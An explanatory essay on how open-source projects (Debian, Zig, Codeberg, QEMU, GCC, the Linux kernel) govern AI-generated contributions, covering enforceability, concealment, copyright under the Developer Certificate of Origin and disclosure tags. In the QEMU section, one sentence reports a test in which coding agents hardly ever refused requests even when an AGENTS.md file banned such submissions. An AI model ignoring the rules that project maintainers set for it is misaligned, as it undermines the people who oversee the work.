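Gentoo's ban led Tiago Bortoletto Vaz to ask in May 2024 whether Debian should move in the same direction. Russ Allbery replied in *A policy on use of AI-generated content in Debian* (2024) that supporters of Gentoo's approach admitted it was unenforceable, "which to me means that it's not a great policy". He said Debian did not make rules about the tools people used on their own machines. He expected any copyright trouble to come mostly from upstream software, where Debian probably could not even detect AI use, so he thought it should wait for credible reports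 and treat them like any other licence violation. If someone flooded the project with poor work, he added, members could already complain and ask them to stop.

*Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports Vaz's reply that AI output was already causing problems in applications to become a Debian developer, though nobody could prove it. Vaz thought an explicit position would educate people who had begun to use LLMs without thinking. Sam Hartman, who assesses applicants, would regard substantial undisclosed use as a breach of trust even without a policy. Within a week, Vaz concluded that Debian was far from a consensus.

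Allbery and Górny both thought detection was unrealistic, and Allbery was willing to consider a position statement, which is roughly what Górny said the Gentoo policy was. They disagreed about whether to word the statement as a prohibition, which would mean that anyone who kept using AI was breaking a rule.

Debian returned to the question in February 2026, when Lucas Nussbaum (2026), in *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, circulated a draft that would allow AI use under conditions. He disclosed that an AI tool had suggested one of its clauses. By August, Debian's developers had eight proposals to rank, along with "none of the above". In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), several of the drafters accepted that nobody could reliably detect AI use but drew different conclusions from it. Those who wanted a full ban conceded that enforcement could be a challenge, but called the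 ban "a statement of intent" and trusted the community to follow it in good faith. Those who objected to AI on climate grounds concluded that their text could only be a position statement. A third group called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable" and made contributors responsible instead.

| Proposal | For and against, compared with "none of the above" | For and against, compared with the winner |
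|---|---|---|
| Ban all contributions made with LLM assistance | 144 to 257 | 115 to 287 |
| Ban AI output, but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 to 192 | 139 to 251 |
| Allow AI, and expect disclosure of significant use | 267 to 139 | 148 to 203 |
| Allow AI, and encourage disclosure (the winner) | 281 to 126 | – |

The full ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have amended Debian's Social Contract, one of the project's founding documents, but it did not get even a simple majority. A narrow majority did prefer the ban on AI output to no decision, so Debian's developers did not reject every kind of ban. They liked the most permissive of these four options best. The tallies do not show how much the difficulty of enforcement influenced voters. Allbery seconded both the proposal that described a ban as unenforceable and the one to exclude AI output, although seconding only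 helps to put an option on the ballot.

The winning side also lost people. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that the person who wrote the winning text later regretted "the loss of contributors", but acknowledged that Debian would have lost some whichever option won. A ban burdens honest AI users, and accepting AI output can likewise burden people who do not want to work in a project that allows it.

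### Zig's bet on newcomers

Zig's ban is much more detailed than Gentoo's, and it has grown. The version Willison (2026) quoted in April 2026 covered issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, including translated ones. Zig's *Code of Conduct* now also forbids contributors to paraphrase LLM output, correct spelling or grammar with an LLM, share ideas that came from brainstorming with one, or use one to find bugs. People may write in their native language and leave translation to the reader. The rules apply in Zig's code repositories, chat channel and development forum.

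Two other rules directly affect honesty. Participants may not publicly accuse anyone of breaking the code of conduct and must take complaints to Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, or to Loris Cro. This protects innocent people from a public argument about whether they used AI. The code also says "No talking about use of chatbot/LLM services", so a contributor who volunteers that they used an LLM in a space the code covers appears to break a second rule.

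Cro defends the ban by treating the review of a newcomer's imperfect work as a bet on the person. The benefits include help fixing faults found after a change is merged. Cro's examples of successful bets are Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig compile the files that give Windows programs their icons, and Frank Denis, who contributed to Zig's cryptography library. LLM users had mostly been bad bets. They sent changes that did not compile, or first pull requests of 10,000 lines, while good work by others waited so long for review that its authors might have lost interest.

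The argument does not require every LLM user to be a bad contributor, or every one of them to obey. Suppose 120 newcomers send pull requests and the core team has time for 60, chosen at random. Eighty of the newcomers do not use LLMs, 20 use them but would leave if Zig forbade it, and 20 would use them and conceal it. On average, the team gains 10 hours from each newcomer who does not use LLMs, after subtracting the time spent on review, and loses 10 hours on each concealer, who never learns the code. Under the ban, 100 newcomers remain, and the average gain is

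(80 × 10 − 20 × 10) / 100 = 6 hours,

or 360 hours over 60 newcomers. Without the ban, the result depends on the 20 honest LLM users. If they are as poor a bet as the concealers, the team gains only 200 hours. If they are as good as the people who do not use LLMs, it gains 400, and the ban has cost it 40 hours. In general, the ban pays if the people it drives away are worth less, on average, than everyone who remains, including the concealers.

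Cro believes this condition holds for Zig, but the evidence comes only from LLM users the maintainers noticed. Cro concedes that someone could "in theory be a valid contributor" while using LLMs, but defends the ban on the grounds that Zig has many other people to choose from.

By this standard, a capable contributor who conceals AI use may do no harm. If they understand their changes and stay to maintain them, the bet has succeeded even though they broke the rule. Cro's argument gives Zig little reason to exclude them, apart from the damage to trust if the deception is discovered. The harmful case is a contributor who understands little but always has good answers from a model, because maintainers would put more effort into them when their work looked promising. Zig's defence is that such a person must keep up the deception through every later discussion and repair, but that becomes easier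 as models make fewer mistakes. Even with concealed use, Cro's argument therefore still supports the ban as a way to improve the average bet, but it does not help maintainers identify a bad one.

The ban also deters people who do not want to hide anything. Bun, a system for running JavaScript that the AI company Anthropic owns, keeps its own version of Zig and made its compilation four times faster. Willison reports that, because of the ban, Bun's developers do not plan to offer the change to Zig. The loss may be small in this case, since a Zig core contributor said the team would have rejected the patch anyway, for reasons unrelated to AI.

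### Codeberg and the meaning of "mostly"

Zig keeps its code on Codeberg, a GitHub alternative run by a German non-profit association. In July 2026, the association's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to restrict AI-generated projects (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*). About half of the active members took part. The new terms of use prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Unlike a contribution ban, which governs what one project accepts, this rule limits which projects may use the site.

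Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues give cost as one of the main reasons. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700, and some single-developer projects use as much storage and automated testing as Codeberg's largest community projects, despite having almost no users.

Codeberg set no percentage for "mostly", and its moderators do not plan to scan repositories automatically or list projects for removal. Under its informal guidelines, a project is unlikely to be affected if an active community maintains it, if it has a significant history from before LLMs, or if its maintainers merely accepted some AI-written contributions from others. Small experiments and personal scripts are officially discouraged but likely to be tolerated. Projects may no longer be welcome if agents create them autonomously, if people write them with heavy use of LLMs, or if they use far more resources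 than the people involved could have needed working by hand.

Moderators can see a project's users, history and storage without knowing who or what wrote each line, so the rule is easier to apply than Gentoo's or Zig's, but less predictable. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, objects that nobody can assign percentages of authorship to work done with AI. He wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, and argues that a democratic vote does not make a decision good for the people who already depend on the site. SourceHut (2026), another code-hosting service, announced its own restrictions in August. Its staff made the decision after a discussion in which they found broad support for limits.

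The guidelines also list users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them. Someone who breaks Zig's ban may therefore risk their standing with the host as well as with Zig. In the earlier model, this raises the penalty *F* but leaves the chance of proof unchanged.

### Do unenforceable rules breed lying?

In late July 2026, the maintainers of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, announced a policy of declining substantial contributions containing LLM output. Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux, argued over whether anyone could enforce it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026) collects their main comments.

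A commenter called quotemstr argued that "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty". On this view, a ban that produces covert AI use does more harm than good. Two years earlier, readers of Brockmeier's report on Debian had given examples. JoeBuck thought a ban might lead applicants with weak English to hide their use of an LLM for writing. Another reader, Baughn, used AI almost entirely to complete lines already clear in Baughn's mind. Under a ban, Baughn would not break the rule or spend hours typing the same letters by hand, and so would not contribute. Baughn had no plans to contribute to Debian anyway, but a ban would turn away anyone with the same habits and scruples.

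quotemstr is right that a ban leads some people to conceal AI use that they would otherwise have disclosed. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how many others stop using AI or never send their careless work, and nobody has counted either group.

dskoll defended such rules on the ground that people who deliberately break them "eventually slip up". A liar has to answer questions about code they did not write and keep their story straight for years, in a community where reputation matters. The strength of this argument depends on how long they stay. If each contribution carries an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure after *n* contributions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 10% after 5 contributions and 64% after 50. The argument therefore has some force for regular contributors and very little for a stranger who sends one patch and disappears. It also assumes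 that the risk stays at 2%, when people may become better at concealment with practice and their tools make fewer telling mistakes.

Other defenders see the rule mainly as something to cite. raven667 (2024) wanted projects to state principles without policing them proactively, so that maintainers have a rule to cite when a problem arises. Steve Rostedt, a Linux kernel developer, similarly argued in remarks published by LWN (2025) that a clear policy gives a maintainer who does not want to deal with AI-generated code "something to point to if push comes to shove". Citing a rule saves time if the contributor agrees that they used AI, because nobody then has to debate the merits of the code.

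If the contributor denies using AI, the rule may start an argument instead of ending one. Another LWN reader, mb, estimated that working out whether a contribution came from AI already accounts for 90% of the wasted time, and thought that citing a ban without a technical explanation would bring still more messages from the submitter. A maintainer who closes a pull request as AI-generated, rather than for a visible fault, is making a claim about what the contributor did in private, which the contributor knows more about.

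### Maintainers who say they can tell

Kelley calls it "a common misconception" that Zig's maintainers cannot tell who uses an LLM. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Kelley argued that the mistakes people make are fundamentally different from those LLMs make, and that people who work with coding agents have a "digital smell" they do not notice themselves, just as smokers do not notice their own smell when they enter a room of non-smokers. The maintainer of the Linux manual pages, who posts on LWN as alx.manpages, similarly reported that occasional contributors who use AI for non-trivial work tend to get something basic wrong two lines away from where they did the same thing perfectly, and that there is nearly always a line that "screams 'AI'".

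bluca, a developer of the Linux system manager systemd, held the opposite view. When a competent programmer uses a recent model, bluca wrote, the result is "simply indistinguishable" from other work. lechynte reports that systemd had dropped its requirement to label AI-assisted commits because the label had become pointless.

These statements can all be true, because the maintainers are describing different contributions. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted patches, of which 30 are clumsy and 70 careful. A maintainer notices only the clumsy ones and asks about each, and every contributor admits using AI. The maintainer's suspicions were all correct, but they missed 70% of the cases. Their experience would have been the same if there had been no careful patches. lechynte calls this a survivorship bias, because nobody learns of the good code that a competent programmer produced with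 an LLM, so those who say they can always tell have only seen the bad cases.

TechSpot reports that Kelley called chatbot contributions "invariably garbage", but Kelley also admits that Zig surely did not catch every LLM-assisted pull request. Any that passed unnoticed cannot have been obvious garbage. In a blind test, maintainers could judge patches whose origin only the organisers knew. The results could show how many LLM-assisted patches maintainers miss and how often they suspect honest contributors.

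Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues observe a growing number of cases of people being falsely accused of using an LLM after putting real effort into analysing a problem. A participant in the forum discussion *GCC bans AI contributions* mentions a case on GCC's bug tracker in which someone mistook code for AI output. The participant saw no test for deciding such cases and no way to appeal. GCC's *AI Policy* does ask maintainers to presume good faith and to guide contributors who have not yet followed the rules.

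Asking people privately may work better than accusing them. When the manual-pages maintainer told contributors of the suspicion, they admitted using AI. Some then rewrote the patch by hand, and others left. They had relatively little to lose by admitting it, because they could still contribute. cyrneko describes a harsher procedure in another project. Its maintainers reject the pull request if the contributor admits AI use, and rely on their own judgement if the contributor denies it. If they find out only after accepting the code, they rewrite it and exclude the contributor. Someone who thinks the maintainers will believe a denial therefore has a reason to lie. The threat of exclusion offsets that reason only if the lie is likely to be discovered. Letting contributors rewrite the patch weakens the reason to lie even for people who would never be caught.

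## QEMU and GCC: bans built on a legal certificate

Gentoo and Zig ask contributors not to use AI and trust them to comply. The developers of QEMU, a machine emulator, were concerned instead about the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which every QEMU contributor must sign. In June 2025 they concluded that it was unclear how even a contributor who was completely open about using AI could honestly sign it, and they banned AI output because they would not accept the legal risk. The maintainers of GCC adopted a ban on similar grounds a year later, with exceptions for small changes and tests. In December 2026 QEMU's developers replaced their ban with a more limited one.

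### What a sign-off certifies

QEMU's *Code provenance* reproduces the certificate, which has four clauses. A contributor who adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifies that (a), (b) or (c) is true, and also agrees to (d):

- (a) The contributor created the work, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence named in the file.
- (b) The work builds on earlier work that, as far as the contributor knows, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives them the right to submit their version.
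- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the work directly to the contributor, who has not changed it.
- (d) The project may keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely, and may redistribute it.

Someone who writes a patch by hand can rely on (a), someone who adapts a function from another program can look up its licence and rely on (b), and someone who forwards a colleague's patch can rely on (c). A QEMU maintainer who accepts a patch checks that the author's line is present and adds their own, but does not investigate whether the author's statement is true. Contributors don't have to use their legal name, as long as they sign with the identity the community knows them by.

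AI output fits these clauses badly. A language model learns from large amounts of code under many licences and sometimes reproduces a passage of it. The user sees neither the original nor its licence, so they can't check the licence for clause (b). Clause (c) requires that a *person* has certified the work, and a model is not a person. Someone who reworks a model's output has created it "in part", as clause (a) requires, but they must also have the right to submit all of it, which depends on whether the model copied anything.

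### Why QEMU banned AI output

Daniel Berrangé drafted QEMU's ban more than a year before the project adopted it. Armbruster (2025, *docs*), who revived the draft, reports that Berrangé had held it back because he feared it went too far in interpreting the DCO. Berrangé described himself as "anti-risk" and not opposed to AI tools as such. He argued that everyone knew the tools existed, so QEMU was tacitly accepting their output by staying silent. The law on that output was unsettled and vendors tended to play down the problem, so he did not find it credible for a contributor to claim compliance with DCO clause (b) or (c). He concluded that QEMU should not knowingly accept AI-generated code.

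Armbruster softened the text, replacing the claim that compliance was impossible with a statement that it was unclear how anyone could comply and that the project would not take the legal risk. Armbruster preferred to start with a simple, strict rule because "Relaxing policy is easier than tightening it."

Under the rule, maintainers declined any contribution they knew or suspected contained AI output. Contributors could still use AI for research, debugging and static analysis (checking code without running it), as long as none of the output went into the patch. A model trained only on open-source code would not have solved the problem, because open-source licences differ and some are incompatible with QEMU's.

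The ban makes compliance depend on whether contributors used AI, which they know, rather than on whether the model copied a passage, which they don't. Without a ban, an honest AI user could sign the DCO in good faith and still submit copied code, so what a person loses by lying, *c* in the earlier model, gave QEMU no protection. With a ban, the same person has to stop using AI, leave the project or knowingly break a rule. Maintainers still rely on contributors to be truthful about whether they used AI.

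NetBSD's developers reason in much the same way. They presume that AI output is tainted unless shown otherwise, so nobody has to prove that a particular passage came from somewhere else. Committing AI output requires prior written approval from the core group that leads the project. But the presumption, like QEMU's ban, can only apply to code that someone knows or suspects came from a model.

### Albert's patches and what a signer can know

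GCC, the set of compilers, still had no AI policy in April 2026. That month Christopher Albert, a contributor, wrote on the GCC mailing list (2026) that a substantial part of his recent contributions had been possible only because maintainers engaged seriously with patches he had developed using AI tools. In at least some cases the tools had done more than suggest ideas. Albert had reviewed, tested and signed off every patch, and doubted that he could have fixed so many bugs so well and so quickly without the tools. He warned that GCC might lose "an accountable workflow" if it adopted a strict rule.

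Albert broke no rule, because GCC did not yet have one on AI. But by his account, GCC already contained AI-assisted work before its maintainers decided whether to allow any. A later ban could limit further AI-assisted contributions, but it could not remove the ones already in the code base.

Jonathan Wakely, a GCC maintainer, asked how Albert could attest that a model's output was not copied almost verbatim from another project. Albert answered that the signer takes responsibility for a patch however they produced it, and that people who paste code without checking it create the same problem. The reply on the list was that people who paste code know they did, while someone whose model copied code has no way of knowing, so anyone who asserts that nothing was copied is "making a claim they can't back up".

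They were also discussing two separate copyright problems: whether anyone can own AI output, and whether someone already owns it because the model reproduced their code. On the first, Albert cited the US Copyright Office's view that such output may be protected if a person has selected, arranged or modified it. A contributor who carefully reworks a model's output has a stronger claim to authorship, but may still have kept a passage that belongs to someone else.

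To indicate the size of that risk, Albert cited a GitHub study that found 41 genuine verbatim reproductions of training data in 453,780 Copilot suggestions, or about 0.009%. Almost all were code that many programmers repeat, such as standard headers. The reply was that GitHub sells the tool, and that other research had found language models reproducing copyrighted books.

Even if the figure is right, a risk that looks negligible to one contributor can add up to an uncomfortable one for a project. Suppose each AI-assisted patch contains 10 suggestions. Each patch then has about a 0.09% chance of including a reproduced passage. A project that accepts 1,000 such patches a year should expect an average of 0.9 reproductions, with about a 60% chance of at least one. If only one reproduction in ten is distinctive enough for anyone to own, the chance of a legally troublesome one is still about 9%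 a year. These figures are rough because the study counted suggestions from an autocompletion tool, and coding agents that write whole patches may copy more or less often.

Albert said that as the signer he was willing to take the risk, and the reply was, "That doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it."

### QEMU's search for exceptions

QEMU's ban allowed contributors to ask for exceptions, but at first they had to show a clear licence and copyright status for the tool's output. In *docs/code-provenance*, Paolo Bonzini (2025) wrote in September 2025 that this was "almost asking for the impossible". He proposed also allowing exceptions for changes with little or no creative content.

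The version that QEMU merged was more informal. Contributors explain what they want to use AI for and try to agree with the project on why someone could credibly claim to comply with the DCO in that case. Bonzini said that exceptions do not "solve the AI copyright problem". They record an argument that a reasonable contributor could make and that the project is comfortable with. Bonzini also proposed a standing exception for mechanical changes, arguing that their creativity lies in deciding what to change rather than how. QEMU's documentation still listed no exceptions in August 2026.

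During a March 2026 discussion of QEMU's *AGENTS.md* (2026), a file of instructions for coding agents, Berrangé proposed telling agents to decline any request for code meant for submission to QEMU. Users could still tell an agent that their work was a private experiment. Yang and colleagues' test suggests that the instruction might have achieved little, since agents hardly ever refused even when such a file contained a ban.

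By May, Bonzini wanted to relax the ban itself. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026) argued that a complete ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify as the tools improved. He still worried about copied code, but he now thought the risk was lower because projects that accepted AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble, and organisations such as the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. He also noted that QEMU's individual developers lack a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

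Nor did he think that careful review could solve the problem, since a reviewer is no better placed than the contributor to recognise a passage from an unknown program. He therefore proposed to allow AI output where a copyright violation would be easy to undo and unlikely to spread:

- mechanical changes, although contributors should preferably use an ordinary, predictable tool if one can do the job
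- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and code comments
- tests

Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Contributors would add a disclosure tag, such as "AI-used-for: tests, docs", to tell reviewers where they had used AI. They would not have to name the model or mention autocompletion.

Bonzini gave reviewers' workload as another reason for the limits. AI reduces the work of writing a patch but not the work of understanding it, and reviewers can no longer assume that the author has thought through every line.

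Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, agreed with most of this but objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. He argued that a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for extra work if the ban is meant to spare maintainers work. But if it is meant to limit how much code QEMU must remove when a contribution turns out to be tainted, he thought the whole project should enforce the ban consistently, because the damage extends beyond one maintainer's area.

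Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to judge that some code is so specific to QEMU that the model is unlikely to have copied it. Bonzini gave examples, including repetitive code whose form is largely determined by a specification that a person wrote. These are good reasons to think some large changes are low-risk, but not reasons to let one maintainer decide for everyone. NetBSD's rule, which leaves approval to the core group, is closer to what Maydell wanted.

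Maydell was also uneasy about AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers check documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, which is lost if a model just describes what the code already does. He had no objection to people using AI to translate or correct their own text. Bonzini agreed with both points but still thought some uses worth exploring. The exchange shows a weakness in allowing AI contributions based on how easy they are to remove, because someone has to notice that a page of documentation is wrong before deleting it.

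### What QEMU's developers adopted

The complete ban was still in QEMU's documentation in August 2026. On 7 December, OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reported that the developers had replaced it. The new rules accept AI-generated code under conditions, require the "AI-used-for" tag, and hold submitters responsible for the code. They do not cover large changes. The community had reached no consensus on those and postponed a decision. The new rules therefore keep the central idea of Bonzini's proposal, although OpenNET mentions no 20-line limit.

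Under the rules, only people may write to maintainers, open pull requests, file issues or post to the mailing list. They may use AI to correct the grammar of text they have written, and may quote the results of automated bug-finding tools.

QEMU's developers had good reason to add this. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a sharp rise in bug reports from about March 2026. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a test program, but it was still hard to tell whether the fault mattered. A rule about the origin of code did not help the maintainers with this, because a bug report can waste hours of their time without contributing any code.

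### GCC's threshold

A week after the exchange between Albert and Wakely, GCC's steering committee approved a working group led by Wakely and gave it no more than three months for an initial assessment (GCC, 2026). The draft Wakely had described on the mailing list would have allowed AI for ideas and testing but not for writing code. The policy GCC announced in July is somewhat looser.

GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. The policy does not define the term or set a line count. The term reflects the idea that copyright does not protect a change that is too slight or routine. QEMU's developers have long applied the same idea by not requiring a sign-off from a secondary author whose part in a patch was too trivial for copyright.

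Maintainers may accept AI-generated changes below that threshold and AI-generated test cases of any size. In either case, the commit message must include an "Assisted-by" tag, which the Linux kernel's rules also required at the time. A person who understands the change must submit it and be prepared to answer questions, and only a person may sign the DCO. Contributors may still use AI for research, debugging and finding bugs. The maintainers will review the policy by the start of 2027.

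The policy does not apply to code that GCC imports from other projects, such as libsanitizer from LLVM. LLVM permits AI tools, so GCC can distribute AI-assisted code that its maintainers would decline as a direct contribution. Gentoo's exemption for upstream software leaves the same gap for someone worried about copyright.

| AI-generated change | QEMU's ban, June 2025 | Bonzini's proposal, May 2026 | GCC's policy, July 2026 |
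|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fix | Decline | Accept up to 20 lines | May accept if legally insignificant |
| Mechanical change | Decline | Accept | May accept if legally insignificant |
| Documentation | Decline | Accept | May accept if legally insignificant |
| Tests | Decline | Accept | May accept at any size |
| Large change to core code | Decline | Only if a maintainer agrees first | Decline |

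Bonzini and the GCC maintainers arrive at similar lists for different reasons. GCC's general threshold depends on whether anyone could copyright the change, while Bonzini's limits depend on how hard the change would be to remove. These criteria can give different results, because a 20-line fix may contain original, copyrighted code and still be easy to remove. Tests fit Bonzini's criterion well because the program runs without them and little else depends on them.

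### How much damage the thresholds prevent

Such thresholds limit the damage from AI code that a project allows, but do much less about AI code that people conceal. For example, suppose contributors want to use AI for 200 patches a year, of which 150 are small fixes, tests or documentation and 50 change core code. As in the earlier example, 40% of these contributors would conceal AI use if a rule forbade it, and the rest would obey. One AI-assisted patch in 100 contains copied code. Removing it takes 2 hours from a small patch and 200 hours from core code that other parts have come to depend on.

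| Rule | Small AI patches | Core AI patches | Expected removal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 60, all concealed | 20, all concealed | 1.2 + 40 = 41.2 hours |
| Small patches allowed | 150 | 20, all concealed | 3 + 40 = 43 hours |

Allowing small patches adds less than two hours of expected work and gives the project 90 patches that honest contributors would otherwise have written by hand or not at all. This supports Bonzini's choice of where to relax the ban. But nearly all the expected damage comes from the 20 concealed core patches, which neither rule prevents.

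The threshold might change that number indirectly. People allowed to use AI openly for small work have less reason to hide it, and some may stop there. Others may get used to the tools and exceed the limit. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A partial permission also leaves a better record. If a model turns out to have copied from some program, maintainers need to find the patches it helped to write. People who used AI under a complete ban will have left no tags, but under Bonzini's proposal maintainers can search for "AI-used-for" and check those patches first. The record would be more useful if the tag named the model, because maintainers would otherwise have to check every tagged patch when one company's model had a problem. Concealed core patches, which would be the hardest to remove, would still be missing from the record.

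### When the certificate is false

A contributor who hides their AI use breaks the ban, but the certificate they sign may still be true if the model copied nothing and they had the right to submit the result. Someone who uses AI openly and carefully may sign a false certificate in good faith, because the model copied a passage they did not recognise.

The signer's honesty makes little difference to the owner of copied code, because signers cannot give a project rights they never had. In the United States, for example, a distributor can infringe copyright without knowing it, although a court may award lower damages against someone who infringed innocently.

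The certificate matters more between the project and the contributor. Text proposed in the discussion of exceptions in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance* held the author responsible for the whole submission even after maintainers had granted an exception. That gives a project someone to blame, but it might not recover much compensation, since the signer may be a volunteer with little money. A written ban may also help a project show that it took reasonable care. That argument would be weaker if a maintainer had suspected AI use and merged the patch anyway, which may be one reason QEMU's original rule covered suspected as well as known use.

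No open-source project appears to have had to remove code because an AI tool copied it, and Bonzini remarked that projects accepting AI-generated code had avoided serious legal trouble. This is some evidence that the risk is small, but it is weaker than it looks, because the owner of copied code would first have to find it in another program. Even then, nobody might connect the copying with AI unless the contributor had disclosed using it.

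If it did happen, Albert expected GCC to add the missing attribution or rewrite the passage. That would fix the current version, but the copied code would remain in earlier releases and in the project's public history, which clause (d) allows GCC to keep indefinitely.

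## The Linux kernel: a disclosure tag that many ignore

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were using an "Assisted-by" tag before GCC's maintainers adopted one. Contributors email patches to the maintainers of subsystems such as networking and memory management, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has the final say. The project has never banned AI output. Under the rules that Torvalds merged in February 2026, contributors may submit it as long as a person takes responsibility for the patch, and they should add a tag that records the tool.

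The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* (2026) makes the person who submits a patch responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, complying with the licence and signing the DCO. AI agents must not sign it. The original version asked for a tag naming the AI tool, the model and any specialised analysis programs, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Contributors did not have to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. The page said contributions "should" include the tag. The kernel's general guide to submitting patches was firmer, warning that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

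### Who the documentation is for

The demand for disclosure goes back to a patch that Steve Rostedt accepted without knowing that AI had written all of it. In an exchange with Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), a memory-management maintainer, he recalled that he "made a stink" when he found out because he wanted full transparency. At a summit in late 2025, maintainers agreed that people must answer for their patches, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to document this consensus but did not commit to enforcing it.

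The wording caused an argument in January 2026. Stoakes thought it silly to treat LLMs as just another tool, and wanted the guidelines to address "AI slop", or careless AI output. Torvalds (2026), in *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, saw no point in addressing slop there, because "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". He wrote that the documentation "is for good actors", and he did not want it to take sides between those who expect AI to bring disaster and those who expect it to revolutionise programming.

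Stoakes answered the next day that he was not naive enough to think a document would stop slop. He wanted maintainers to be able to cite it when they rejected a series (a set of related patches). He also feared that press reports of the kernel accepting AI patches would lead people to submit many more such patches.

Torvalds was talking about submitters and Stoakes about maintainers, so both could be right. A rule that careless submitters ignore can still help a maintainer turn them away, provided the maintainer does not first have to prove that they used AI. The kernel's guidelines on generated content, as Stoakes later quoted them, tell contributors not to submit anything they cannot understand and defend, and entitle maintainers to reject such a patch series without detailed review. Maintainers can apply this clause without proving AI use, because anyone on the mailing list can see when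 a contributor cannot answer questions.

### The July dispute

A contributor who had followed the rule set off an argument about abolishing it. Jori Koolstra had added the model's name to some clean-up commits after reading the page on coding assistants, as Koolstra told Stoakes. On 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026) complained in *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Brauner believed that most people outside the core group did not disclose their AI use, and he would have preferred to drop the requirement. As a minimum, he proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to take care.

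Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling on copyright went against a particular LLM, or if one proved prone to certain security flaws, maintainers could find the commits it had helped to write. Corbet could not say whether either would ever prove useful. He thought the maintainers should enforce disclosure seriously or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful." He added that some people did comply. In the first test release of Linux 7.2, 706 commits, or about 5%, carried the tag.

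As in other projects, how good that disclosure rate is depends on how many patches people really write with LLMs, a question Corbet also asked. The count also misses some honest contributors, because Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, had a script that deleted the tags before patches entered the kernel's history. Brauner, who had been rewriting the tags to "LLM", said he might start deleting them too. If maintainers who delete the tags handled a fifth of all commits, an overall rate of 5% would mean a rate of about 6% in the rest of the kernel.

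On 2 July, Jeff Layton proposed *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wrote that not everyone followed the requirement, that it advertised proprietary products, and that it was unclear why the kernel collected the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, opposed the change. He wanted to get people to follow the rule, and said contributors could make up a name for the tool if they liked. He only needed to know that he should review a patch as LLM work. If he suspected undeclared use, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". Stoakes agreed entirely.

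Corbet added that ignorance of the rules was one of the biggest reasons people failed to follow them. When he asked documentation contributors where their work came from, they tended to "come clean, apologize, and add the tags going forward".

Layton said he had no strong preference about keeping the tag, but wanted to know what it was for. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Kroah-Hartman did the same, and did not care what the tag contained as long as it showed that the patch "needs to be evaluated differently" from purely human work.

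David Hildenbrand (2026), who also works on memory management, found that the tag helped him only a little. He could not tell from it how a contributor had used an LLM, and when it was missing, he could not tell whether they had used one at all. He had earlier suggested adding a few words of explanation, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

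By 3 July, according to a summary by Koolstra (2026), there was "quite a bit of consensus" that how someone had used an LLM mattered more than the fact that they had, and that naming products did not help the community. Hildenbrand drafted a rule that required a short description whenever AI had generated significant portions of the code, comments or patch description. Stoakes liked the rule, but the published text did not include it.

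On 22 July, Corbet reposted Brauner's shorter tag instead. He was nervous about applying it because he did not think setting policy was his role and he wanted to be sure of a consensus. He asked for the view of the Technical Advisory Board, the group of kernel developers that the rule had come from, and asked whether the change would persuade a maintainer who deleted the tags to stop. Several developers, including Layton, approved the patch. By August, the development version of the kernel's documentation gave the tag as "Assisted-by: LLM".

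The requirement therefore survived, but the tag now does little for either purpose Corbet had recalled. If one company's model turned out to have copied code, maintainers would have to check every tagged commit, as they would with QEMU's "AI-used-for" tag. That may be a small loss, since Krzysztof Kozlowski, another maintainer, said in an exchange with Stoakes that he doubted anyone would go back through the history and revert those commits.

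The remaining purpose is to guide reviewers, who need the information only until they have dealt with the patch. Hildenbrand considered the information irrelevant in the permanent history, and Pinchart slightly preferred to leave it out. Stoakes hoped that tags in the history might help compare bug rates with and without LLMs. Chuck Lever objected that self-reported labels were almost useless for analysis, and Stoakes agreed that their value as data was highly dubious.

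### Why contributors leave the tag out

Some contributors have never seen the rule, which was easy to miss. Stoakes pointed out that the page about the tag and the guidelines on generated content did not link to each other. Hildenbrand thought some document asked people to explain how they had used AI, but could not immediately find it.

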